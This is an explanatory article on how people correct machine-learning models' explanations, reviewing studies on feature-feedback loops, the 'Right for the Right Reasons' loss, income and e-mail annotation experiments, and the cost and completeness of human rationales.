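# Human feedback on model explanations: why it is incomplete and inaccurate, and what combining and checking it can fix

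## What does it mean to correct a model's explanation?

A machine-learning model learns from examples to turn an input into a prediction. It might sort e-mails into folders, diagnose disease from chest scans, or classify film reviews as positive or negative. People usually correct such a model by replacing its wrong predictions with the right labels. With explanation feedback, the system also shows the reasons for a prediction, and a person says what is wrong with those reasons, even if the prediction is right. Developers then use that feedback to update the model.

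The idea is older than the current interest in explainable AI. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces it to work by Croft and Das in 1990. It has several names. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues call it explanatory interactive learning in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call it debugging in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of fifteen studies on language-processing systems. An annotator, meaning anyone who gives such feedback, may be a crowdworker, an end user or a specialist such as a doctor.

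The usual reason to correct a model's explanation is to find shortcuts. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a word, a column of a table or a region of an image, and a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound reason for that label. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recall a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of readmission to hospital. This was true in the records because patients with asthma had received better care from the start, but it was a dangerous rule for deciding who needs care. Measuring accuracy on more records of the same kind would not expose the fault, since the same pattern would hold there too, so someone has to examine the model's reasons.

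### The loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni divide the process into three steps: people see an explanation, they give feedback on it, and the developers or an automatic routine use the feedback to update the model. One of their examples comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. The model sorted newsgroup postings by topic, and its training data contained many accidental clues. The researchers showed crowdworkers explanations of ten predictions and asked which words should not have scored highly. They deleted those words from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process twice. The model generalised better after every round.

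Correcting a label gives a person much less control than correcting an explanation. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who tells a mail program that a colleague's message about baseball is personal rather than work-related. This corrects the label for one message, but it doesn't let the user control which words the program will rely on for the next. If the program showed its explanation, the user could point out which words it should rely on.

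### What the person sees

Most explanations that people correct are feature attributions, which score each feature by how much it pushed one prediction up or down. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, the score is the weight times the feature's value.

Deep networks have no such list of weights, so researchers compute the scores indirectly. One method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if a feature changed slightly. LIME instead alters the input many times, records the resulting outputs, and fits a simple linear model that approximates the network for inputs close to the original. The person then sees the linear model's weights.

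Suppose a film-review classifier adds up a weight for each occurrence of a word and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It gives "dull" a weight of -1.0, a certain director's name +0.9 and the word "minutes" +0.6, and ignores everything else. "Dull" is a fair reason to label a review negative. The other two are shortcuts that happened to appear in favourable reviews in the training data. A negative review that contains each of the three once scores -1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = +0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive.

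Real classifiers behave much like this. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a simple word-weighting model to film reviews and found "spielberg" among the strongly positive words, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name of the actor Steven Seagal counted against a film more heavily than the word "failure". A reader might well spot those two shortcuts, but others are less obvious. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" negative because "movie" (-0.236) slightly outweighed "good" (+0.231).

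### What the person can say back

The forms of feedback differ in how much they let a person express. In text classification, most systems have people mark words in the explanation as relevant or irrelevant. Other researchers skip the model's explanation and have people mark the parts of the input that justify the label. These marks are called a rationale, or a "highlight explanation" in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022). For images, Pesenti and colleagues had participants drag a misplaced box onto the face that a classifier had supposedly detected. With a mark, a person can indicate whether a feature should count, but usually not how much.

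Changing a weight specifies how much a feature should count. EluciDebug, an early system for sorting e-mail, showed users how much each word mattered and let them adjust the weights. This feedback is precise, but users have to choose a number even if they don't have one in mind.

A rating is cruder because it shows that something is wrong but not where. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), crowdworkers teaching a model to predict incomes rated each explanation as a whole, and could also comment in their own words. Free text is the richest form of feedback and the hardest to use. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite work on hate speech in which an annotator could write that two neighbouring words should both score higher, and so should their combination. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, researchers most often use a parser to turn such a sentence into a logical rule. They then use the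 rule to label new examples, and some of those labels will be wrong.

### Three ways to apply the feedback

The quickest correction is to change the model's parameters directly. For the film-review classifier, that means setting the director's weight to zero. The model doesn't need retraining, and the annotator can see the effect at once. If the annotator gave only a direction, somebody has to choose how far to move the weight. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) raised a word's weight by 20% for the class the annotator said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the opposite class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, whose survey covers the study, remark that it is not clear why 20% was chosen or whether it is best. If the weight of the director's name were cut by 20% at a time, it would take four cuts before the example review came out negative.

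People can change a model directly only if they can read its parameters. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) explains that many different opaque networks can share the same simple approximation, so changing the approximation does not determine any particular change to the network.

A second way avoids this problem by changing the training data, which works for any model that developers can retrain. They can delete the unwanted words, as in the newsgroup experiment, or add examples. CAIPI, a method by Teso and Kersting (2019), makes copies of an example that differ only in the feature the annotator called irrelevant. Lee and colleagues use a similar method in a system that recommends research papers. When a user asks for more papers about "agents", the system finds similar papers containing that word, labels them as wanted, gives the closest ones the most weight and retrains.

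The remaining way is to change the training process, most often by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The added term penalises the model when its explanation departs from the human feedback, an approach called explanation-guided training. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which technique suits which task, and a year later Hartmann and Sonntag found almost none that compared methods.

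### The "Right for the Right Reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues train a model by minimising

$$L(\theta,X,y,A)=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where

$$g_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}$$

There are N training examples, D features per example and K classes, indexed by n, d and k. The sums run over all three indices. X contains all the inputs, and x_nd is the value of feature d in example n. The label y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model assigns to that class. θ is the set of model parameters, and θ_i is one of them.

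The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The middle term contains the human feedback. A is a table of zeros and ones, and A_nd = 1 means that feature d should be irrelevant to example n. The gradient for that feature, g_nd, measures how far the log probabilities, added up over the classes, would move if the feature changed slightly. The loss squares the result, so its sign doesn't matter, and λ₁ sets the weight of this term relative to the first. The last term discourages large parameters, and λ₂ sets how strongly.

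When A_nd = 0, the bracket is zero however heavily the model relies on the feature, so the feature adds nothing to the penalty. If the classifier in the film-review example is a logistic model, with weight w_d on word d and probability p of a positive verdict, the bracket equals A_nd · w_d · (1 - 2p). At a score of +0.5, p is about 0.62. If an annotator marks the director's name, it contributes about 0.049 before multiplication by λ₁, and training can reduce that by shrinking the name's weight. "Minutes" would have contributed about 0.022, but nobody marked it, so it contributes nothing. Apart from the general shrinkage in the last term, the only pressure on its weight comes from the training labels, which rewarded the shortcut in the first place.

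The table A also cannot encode that a feature should matter more, or by how much. Ross and colleagues deliberately chose to shrink only the gradients of irrelevant features, because they did not know in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be. They also preferred a penalty to outright removal, because the entries in A "may be imprecise even if they are human-provided".

Other losses treat unhighlighted words differently. In the general form that Hartmann and Sonntag give, the added term sums the distance between a human score and the model's score over every word of the input. Suppose an annotator highlights "dull" as the reason for a negative label, and the system records a zero for every other word. Training will then push down the model's scores for the director's name and "minutes", though the annotator never mentioned them, and for any sound reason that the annotator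 forgot to highlight. The effect of an omission therefore depends on how the loss treats unhighlighted words, which the annotator may not know.

Ross and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut in a set of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to one corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without feedback, the model was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images. With the squares marked in A, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. The marks were complete and correct because the researchers had added the squares themselves, whereas people correcting a real model have no list of its shortcuts.

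### Incomplete and inaccurate feedback

In the misread review, an annotator sees the three scores and objects only to the director's name. With the name removed, the review scores -0.4 and is correctly classified as negative, so the annotator might reasonably think the correction is complete. But another negative review, with "dull" once and "minutes" twice, scores -1.0 + 1.2 = +0.2, and the classifier is wrong again.

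That feedback was true but incomplete, because it left out a feature that also needed correcting. Feedback is inaccurate when it gives the wrong feature, direction or amount. The table shows what several corrections would do if developers applied them exactly as given. Both reviews are negative, so their scores should be below zero.

| Correction | "dull", name, "minutes" | "dull", "minutes" twice | Fault in the feedback |
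|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.2 | |
| Remove the name | -0.4 | +0.2 | Incomplete |
| Remove "dull" | +1.5 | +1.2 | Wrong feature |
| Raise "minutes" to +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.6 | Wrong direction |
| Halve the name and "minutes" | -0.25 | -0.4 | Wrong amount |
| Remove the name and "minutes" | -1.0 | -1.0 | None |

The faults can occur together. For example, removing "dull" also leaves both shortcuts in place. The faults also differ in how they affect predictions. Halving both shortcuts corrects them by the wrong amount but still gives the right result for both reviews, while correcting only one shortcut, even by the exact amount, gives the wrong result for the second review. These results depend on the numbers in the example. With the halved weights, the model would still get a review wrong if it contained "dull" once and "minutes" four times.

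### Accurate by what standard?

Feedback can be accurate about what the model does, what holds in the data, or what ought to count. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that the first two can differ. They trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and withheld body mass index. They then calculated attributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. One version gave body mass index no credit, because changing it could not change the output. Another gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model used.

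Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to know what is informative in the data and cares little about any one model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still draws the distinction in the same terms.

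Neither version settles what a model ought to rely on. Wang and Culotta point out that words for certain ethnic groups can be associated with toxic comments online because those groups are often the victims of harassment. A toxicity classifier may use such a word, and the data may support the association. An annotator who strikes out the word is right if they mean that it should not decide whether a comment is toxic, but mistaken if they mean that it predicts nothing.

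Most feedback on explanations is of this last kind, a judgement about what ought to count. It still depends on the first standard, because people can only correct the reasons they are shown. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An annotator who approves a plausible but unfaithful explanation has approved reasoning that the model did not use.

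### The claim and the advice

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that human feedback beyond labels is helpful but "neither complete nor precise". They say it is incomplete because people concentrate on the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the others. They say it is imprecise about amounts because people, especially lay people, are not good at quantitative corrections such as adjusting weights.

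They cite the income study for both halves of the claim, along with a 2019 review by Miller, who concluded that people's explanations are selective and rarely refer to probabilities. They state the second half a little more strongly than the original paper did. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* only suggested that an accurate quantitative correction "may be challenging" for a lay person.

The survey recommends using such feedback with care, relying on collective feedback over that of individuals, and letting people verify and modify their feedback before it updates the model. In the film-review case, a second annotator might notice "minutes", and the first might decide to keep "dull" after checking their own feedback. But this advice is a suggestion drawn from research on human factors, and the survey lists how to combine different people's feedback among its open problems.

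Some feedback may need little correction. Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 713 participants confirmed or moved boxes on blurred photographs, and found the quality of the feedback generally satisfactory. Each photograph had one box and one face, and participants could move the box but not resize it, so they could leave out very little.

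## What do people correct when they are shown an explanation?

Most explanations list several features, unlike a photograph with a single box, so people have to choose what to comment on. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, the income study that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite, recorded what people chose when nobody told them what kind of feedback to give. Bhavya Ghai and colleagues wanted to find out what people would say before anyone built a method for using their comments, so only the labels changed the model.

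### The income study

Ghai and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to help train a model that predicts whether a customer earns more than $80,000 a year. The records came from a census survey and listed each person's age, education, occupation, marital status and similar facts. The researchers picked this task because common sense helps a lot and a good answer requires weighing several features against each other.

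The study used active learning, in which people label the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. The next customer to label was always the one whose predicted chance of a high income was closest to 50%, and the model retrained after every answer. Each participant labelled 40 customers, 20 for an early model that had started from two labelled examples and 20 for a late model that had already learned from 200 more.

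The analysis covered 36 people, with 12 in each of three groups:

- The first group saw a customer's profile and judged the income.
- The second group also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct.
- The third group saw the profile, the prediction and an explanation, and rated the explanation as well.

People in the second and third groups could explain their judgement in their own words, and those in the third could also explain their rating.

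The explanation was a bar chart. The model was a logistic regression, which added up a score in the same way as the film-review classifier but started from a fixed amount, which the chart called the "base chance". It predicted a high income when the score was above zero. The chart showed the five features that changed the score most, with green bars for those that raised it and red bars for those that lowered it. An orange bar showed the base chance, which was negative because most people in the data earned less than $80,000.

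The base chance can make a correct chart look wrong. Suppose the base chance is -2.0 and the chart's five bars are +0.7, +0.4, +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. If the remaining features cancel out, the score is -0.3, so the model predicts a low income even though every feature in the chart points to a high one.

Participants first practised on 20 customers and learned the true answer each time. They also had a reference sheet with the share of people earning over $80,000 for each characteristic, and the best tenth earned a $2 bonus. Even so, in the group with explanations, people's labels matched the census records for 63.3% of the early customers and only 55.0% of the late ones. The people correcting the model's reasons therefore often did not know the right answer themselves.

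### What they commented on

The 12 people who saw explanations left 258 comments across 480 trials. Of these, 116 (44.96%) contained too little information to use, for example because they only agreed or disagreed with the model. The researchers sorted the other 142 by what the person wanted to change.

| Type of comment | Number | Share of usable comments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a weight | 81 | 57% | "Too much weight put into being married" |
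| Remove a feature, reverse its direction or add one | 28 | 20% | "how is divorce a positive thing" |
| Rank or compare features | 12 | 8% | Occupation should rank above marital status |
| Combine or relate features | 10 | 7% | Hours worked matter less in farming and fishing |
| Question the decision logic | 6 | 4% | Every feature points to a high income, but the prediction is low |
| Note a change over time | 5 | 4% | The weight for the same job keeps jumping about |

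People who commented on weights named one to four features, with a median of one. They usually asked for a weight to be raised or lowered without giving a number. Everyone could see the customer's full profile, but only one participant asked for a feature that the chart did not show, which was age. When people wanted to remove a feature or reverse its direction, they often sounded surprised, especially if the feature was race or gender.

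The median of one applies to a single comment. Each person left about twelve usable comments, so someone could object to marital status for one customer and age for the next, covering several features over the session. Ghai and colleagues call the feedback "incremental" for this reason. A system that collects corrections over many cases will therefore get more than the median suggests, though this may take time.

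Some participants mentioned the same feature for one customer after another. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants were steering the feature's weight towards a range they had in mind. A simpler explanation is that they repeated the complaint because they still saw the problem. The model learned only from the labels, so complaints about a weight had no effect on it.

The group that saw predictions without explanations commented on a much narrower set of features. Most of their comments were about occupation, for example that a craft repair job was unlikely to pay over $80,000. These comments were reasonable as claims about income, but occupation was not always the feature that mattered most to the model for that customer. People who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features and often noticed weights that surprised them. The comparison is imperfect because the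 chart group also had a second text box that asked about the explanation. Still, it suggests that an explanation leads people to point out what looks odd in the chart instead of stating the most obvious reason for the answer.

### Agreeing with a wrong prediction

Participants did rate explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones. Among the predictions they rejected, they also tended to give higher ratings to explanations of those that were correct, although this result was weak (p = 0.10). Among the predictions they accepted, their ratings did not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

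This matters for finding shortcuts, because a model that relies on a shortcut is often right. To correct it, someone has to accept the answer but object to the reasons. CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, is built around this kind of feedback. Ghai and colleagues suggest that people may give such feedback less readily than they reject an answer whose reasons they find fairly good.

The study also found that adding an explanation to the model's prediction helped people who had scored high in the practice round to label customers correctly, but made low scorers worse at it (p = 0.03 for the difference). The researchers used these scores to measure knowledge of the task, and had expected explanations to help the least knowledgeable people most. Low scorers who saw explanations were also more likely to be wrong when they agreed with the model (p = 0.05). This is an anchoring effect, in which a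 starting point pulls a person's judgement towards it.

The evidence for anchoring is weak. It comes from comparing two groups of 12, and the second result is right at the study's threshold for significance. A broader measure, how often people agreed with the model at all, gave only p = 0.10. Explanations did not make people reject correct predictions more often, and the anchoring did not measurably harm what the model learned. Still, the direction of the effect is a concern for anyone planning to collect corrections from lay people, since a person who accepts a wrong prediction because the chart looks reasonable is unlikely to correct the chart. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the explanation, or showing only part of it so that it does not reveal the model's answer.

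People who saw explanations also trusted the early model less and the late model more, so their trust matched the model's quality better than it did in the group that only labelled profiles. However, explanations required more effort, at least from people who already knew something about AI, and left people who said they do not enjoy demanding thinking less satisfied.

### "Incomplete", "imprecise" and "heterogeneous"

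Ghai and colleagues describe the feedback as incomplete, imprecise and heterogeneous. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite the study for the first two faults. The feedback is heterogeneous because people differ in the type of feedback they give, how many features they mention and which features they care about. For example, some care about whether it is fair for a model to use a person's gender.

The counts support the last word most directly. They are weaker evidence for "incomplete", because nobody had a list of the weights that were actually wrong. If a chart contained one bad weight and a participant named it, the comment was complete. A median of one shows that comments were short. It is an inference that they left out needed corrections, though a plausible one for an early model trained on a handful of examples.

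"Imprecise" here means only that participants did not volunteer amounts. They gave their feedback in a text box, where people rarely write numbers. The study did not ask for amounts and check them, so it can't show that people would get them wrong. The researchers think that sliders for the weights, or features that people could drag into a new order, might draw out more precise and more complete feedback.

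All the usable comments came from 12 people, so one or two talkative participants could have skewed the proportions. The researchers warn that their list of types may be incomplete. The participants were lay people who would face no consequences if the model performed badly, and a loan officer or a doctor might be more careful. The model was also very easy to explain, with a few features that everybody understands. The researchers expect a more complex model to be harder to judge from a bar chart. A chart of the top five features would also leave out far more of a model with thousands of features, and participants rarely asked for what the chart did not show.

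### Sorting e-mail on paper

An earlier study that used words as features found a different mix. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students without a computer science background printouts of e-mails belonging to an employee of the energy company Enron. The employee had filed the e-mails into four folders for personal messages, résumés, bankruptcy and company news. Learning algorithms had sorted them into the same folders, and each printout included an explanation of the choice. The students thought aloud as they checked the folder, corrected it if necessary and said how the system could do better. They could write or draw anywhere on the printouts.

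Each student worked for 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. One was a rule, such as filing everything from a certain sender under résumés. Another was a list of up to five words that counted for the folder and up to five that counted against it. The third was a similar e-mail from the training data, with the most important shared words outlined.

The students made 331 suggestions, about 25 each. The table sets them beside the usable comments from the income study.

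| What people wanted to change | Ghai and colleagues, income | Stumpf and colleagues, e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 81 (57%) | 39 (12%) |
| Which features the model uses | 28 (20%) | 175 (53%) |
| The order of features | 12 (8%) | included under weights |
| Combinations of features | 10 (7%) | 17 (5%) |
| How the system reads the text | – | 34 (10%) |
| Links between messages or people | – | 14 (4%) |
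| Other | 11 (8%) | 52 (16%) |
| Total | 142 | 331 |

The two studies' categories don't match exactly. The e-mail study counts a request to reverse a feature's direction as a weight change, while the income study groups it with removing and adding features. But this difference can't account for the gap between 57% and 12%.

Much of the gap probably comes from what people were looking at. A bar chart shows amounts, so it prompts comments about amounts, whereas a list of words prompts comments about which words belong on it. The e-mail study's own data support this, since the word lists produced 69% of the suggestions about weights, and the similar e-mails produced 63% of the suggestions about combinations, such as treating a first and last name together. Each column reflects a particular display as well as the people using it, so neither is a reliable record of what people naturally want to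 correct.

The students in the e-mail study also readily proposed words that the system had not listed, which weakens the impression that people hardly ever go beyond the features in the explanation. One said that "qualifications" would be a good word for the résumé folder and wondered why it was missing. The paper doesn't count additions and removals separately, so it is unclear how common this was, but in the income study one person went beyond the listed features once. Words may be easier to suggest. Ghai and colleagues remark that lay people can think of keywords for a topic more easily than they can rank the columns of a table. The setting of the e-mail study was also more encouraging, because a facilitator sat with each student, asked for help in getting the predictions "working as well as they possibly can", and listened to everything the student said.

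Stumpf and colleagues also asked what a computer would need to know to act on each suggestion. It would need general common sense for 36% of the suggestions and knowledge of English for 30%. Another 15% depended on knowledge of the company, such as that Ken Lay was its chief executive. They judged that existing algorithms could incorporate about half of the suggestions and that the rest would need new research.

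Some suggestions were about the explanation rather than the model. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword two e-mails shared, but the algorithm had used every word in the messages, and the explanation had outlined only the shared words with the highest weights. Nobody praised the list of words that counted against a folder, and several students could not work out what it meant. Participants in the income study had similar trouble with the negative base chance, which led to the complaints that all the information pointed the other way. If developers feed such comments straight into training, they will change the model to fix a fault in the explanation.

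Roughly one in five of the students' corrections to labels was wrong. They disagreed with the algorithm's choice of folder for 28% of the messages. Judged by the original owner's filing, they were right for 22% of all messages and wrong for 6%. The study had no equivalent standard for judging their suggestions about words.

### Putting the suggestions into a classifier

*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) reports the same 13 students' feedback again, so it is not a second sample. It adds two experiments in which the researchers applied the students' suggestions about words and weights to a classifier. They trained the classifier on 50 e-mails, used the students' feedback on up to 11 more, and tested it on 371 that neither the classifier nor the students had seen.

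In one experiment the researchers turned each suggestion into a constraint. They deleted from the model any word that a student had removed or given a lower weight. If a student had raised a word's weight, they required the word to count in favour of the folder, and to count for more than the ten most informative words that the student had not chosen. On average, accuracy was lower than when they trained only on the students' corrected folders, by about 5% with feedback on the word lists and about 3% with feedback on the similar e-mails.

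One reason is that the students tended to name the most prominent words in a folder, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, which the classifier had already learned. In some cases, the words they named were also too small a share of the model's words to change its decisions. The researchers add that some constraints did harm by forcing the model into worse settings.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that people focus on whatever differs most from their expectations. The students often named what anyone would expect, and so did the participants in the income study who saw no explanation and kept mentioning occupation. People seem to point out surprises when they criticise a list they are shown, and to state the obvious when they add their own reasons. Both kinds of feedback are incomplete, but the second can also be redundant, since the obvious features are the ones a model is most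 likely to have learned without help.

The other experiment treated each student as a second classifier. For each folder, the researchers collected the words the student called important, and this simple classifier assigned each e-mail to the folder with the most matching words. The researchers then used its most confident choices as extra training examples, weighted by the ordinary classifier's confidence. This method worked better. With feedback on the word lists, it beat training on corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 students, a statistically significant improvement. With feedback on the similar e-mails, it won for 7 of 12 students, which could easily be chance. The same suggestions helped or harmed depending on how the researchers applied them, so a poor result in one system doesn't prove that the feedback itself is useless.

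### Reasons that are not in the explanation

People seem to give even richer reasons when they have no model explanation to react to. Gajos's *Beyond Feature Relevance* describes a pilot study in which people chose between pairs of digital cameras and wrote down why. Some named a single feature, such as a dislike of AA batteries. Others gave a combination of brand and camera type, a minimum resolution, or a condition under which they would have chosen the other camera. A few named something that appeared only in the written description, such as a touch screen, so the model had no feature for it.

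One person volunteered that they would have given up AA batteries for a price difference of $250, which suggests that people may offer amounts without being asked when the units are familiar. Most people know what $250 is worth, whereas few have a feel for the weight of marital status in a logistic regression. Gajos then added the different kinds of reasons to the training data. Combinations, thresholds, general preferences and hypothetical cases each improved the predictions modestly but consistently, and by more than knowing only which features were relevant. A system that only lets people mark features as relevant or irrelevant would have lost these reasons.

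*Talking Back* (2025) makes a related argument for free text. An expert explaining a decision may use a higher-level concept that they derived from the data and that is not among the model's inputs. Even someone who checked every bar in a chart could not express a correction based on that concept by adjusting the bars. The paper suggests that large language models make such criticism easier to collect.

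### When people can change the weights themselves

Later interfaces have included something like the sliders Ghai and colleagues proposed. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) let 58 lay people look through 1,000 loan decisions, mark any as fair or unfair, and adjust the feature weights of a model with 49 features. Participants chose which applications to comment on and how many.

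*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) shows how much people can differ when they set weights. Participants reviewed a model's decisions on applications and seemed able to spot that it treated nationality unfairly. The researchers measured disparate impact, which compares how often two groups receive the favourable decision and equals 1 when the rates are the same. Using all the participants' weight changes together raised it from 0.718 to 0.814. But when the researchers built a separate model from each person's changes, some of those models were less fair than the original. The researchers were surprised that the people who had made the model fairer and those who had made it less fair did not differ significantly in the weight they suggested for nationality. Each person had also changed other weights, so noticing the unfair treatment of nationality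 was not enough to fix it.

People may also want to correct different things as they get used to a system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran two experiments in which people checked whether a classifier had correctly assigned short passages to history or computer science textbooks. The first experiment had 144 crowdworkers and the second had 94 students. The classifier listed its top five words for each passage, and one group could replace them with a list of their own. The researchers measured trust and perceived accuracy rather than which words people replaced, so the results can't confirm or contradict the counts from the income study.

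Each person saw 45 passages in three rounds. The classifier did not change between rounds, but participants thought it was more accurate by the end, including those who had given no feedback and had no reason to expect an update. The students also rated the classifier's words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have been adjusting their own idea of the task to fit the system's reasoning. If so, someone who stops objecting to a model's reasons late in a session may have got used to them. In the same paper's experiment with boxes around objects in images, where each box is plainly right or wrong, participants instead thought that an unchanging system was getting worse.

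## Why do people mention so few features, and what does their silence mean?

When someone looks at a chart of five features and objects to one, the other four may be fine, or the person may have missed a problem or noticed one and not bothered to report it. People stop early for several reasons, and each implies something different about the features they didn't mention.

### Explanations between people are short

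*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; final version 2019) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people produce, select and judge explanations. It concludes that people explain selectively. A second review, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), similarly suggests that answers to why-questions should be contrastive, selective and socially interactive.

A contrastive answer explains why one thing happened rather than another. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people often leave the alternative unstated, and they explain relative to one even when nobody has asked a question. Someone explaining why a film review is negative rather than positive might point to "dull". To explain why it is negative rather than lukewarm, the same person might point to "worst film of the year" instead. Both answers are right, though each leaves out the wording the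 other cites.

People who criticise a model's explanation are probably comparing it with the one they expected, which would explain why they tend to comment on what surprises them. This is an inference from how people explain things to each other.

In conversation, a short answer does little harm because the listener can ask for more. A training routine usually has no step for follow-up questions, so it has to treat the first answer as complete.

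### Features that people never see

People also tend to criticise only what they are shown. In the income study, only one participant asked for a feature outside the chart. Showing more features can make their feedback worse, however. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people became worse at detecting a model's flaws when they could see all its internals, probably because there was too much information. The survey suggests revealing extra detail only when people ask for it.

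Some features will not appear on the screen, and a person's silence about a word they never saw is not evidence about that word.

### What marking costs

Even when people can see every feature, pointing features out takes time. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) measured how much. Four annotators, two who had written the paper and two paid students, read film reviews. They gave some reviews only a label, and for others they also highlighted passages that supported it. The times below are in minutes per kilobyte of text, and a review was about four kilobytes long.

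| Annotator | Label only | Label and passages | Increase | Passages marked per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 times | 5.0 |
| Student A2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.5 times | 10.1 |
| Author AX | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.9 times | 6.5 |
| Author AY | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.4 times | 11.4 |

The researchers report that marking passages roughly doubled the time taken by everyone except A2. They had expected a modest increase, because people already have to find reasons when they choose a label, and marking only makes those reasons explicit. The two people who marked the most passages also had the largest increases, although four people are too few to establish a pattern.

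The instructions also encouraged omissions. They told annotators that they did not have to mark everything, that they could skim plot summaries, and that they were probably "doing too much work" if they went back to a paragraph to look for more.

The overlap between annotators suggests what these omissions meant. AY marked at least part of 80% of the passages that A1 marked, but A1 marked only 40% of AY's. At least one other annotator agreed with 76% of AY's passages, so for roughly a third of them, A2 or AX marked a reason where A1 marked nothing. A1 probably just marked less, because if A1 had looked at those passages and judged them irrelevant, two careful readers would have disagreed with A1 remarkably often.

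Marking reasons doesn't always take this much time. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected over 10,000 judgements from crowdworkers on whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. They found that giving a reason added almost no time once workers had experience of the task. But the workers only had to copy two or three sentences from the page, according to a list of such datasets kept by Utrecht University. Giving a full set of reasons takes much longer than giving a few, which may add almost no time.

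### Enough reasons, or all of them

A person can give a sufficient rationale, which is enough to justify the label, or a comprehensive one, which contains everything that supports the label. In the review "The script is dull, the acting is wooden and the ending is absurd", marking "dull" is sufficient to show that the review is negative, while a comprehensive rationale would also include "wooden" and "absurd".

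Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turn both standards into scores by giving a trained model only part of the text:

$$\text{sufficiency}=1-\max\left(0,\;p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid r)\right)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\max\left(0,\;p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x\setminus r)\right)$$

Here x is the full text, r is the marked words alone, x∖r is the text without them, and ŷ is the label the model gives the full text. Each p is the probability the model assigns to ŷ.

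Suppose a model gives the example review a 95% probability of being negative. Given only "dull", it gives 90%, so the sufficiency of that rationale is 1 - (0.95 - 0.90) = 0.95. Deleting "dull" leaves the probability at 93%, because "wooden" and "absurd" remain, so the rationale's comprehensiveness is only 0.02. If deleting all three words lowers the probability to 50%, the comprehensiveness of the three-word rationale is 0.45.

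DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales. Some of the original annotators had not tried to mark all the evidence, so the researchers hired people to do this for some of the documents. The table compares the original and exhaustive marks for film reviews and for reports of medical trials, where the task was to find out whether a treatment had changed a certain outcome.

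| | Reviews, original | Reviews, exhaustive | Trials, original | Trials, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% | 1.38% | 4.47% |
| Passages per review or question | 7.6 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Average passage length, in words | 6.6 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 35.2 |

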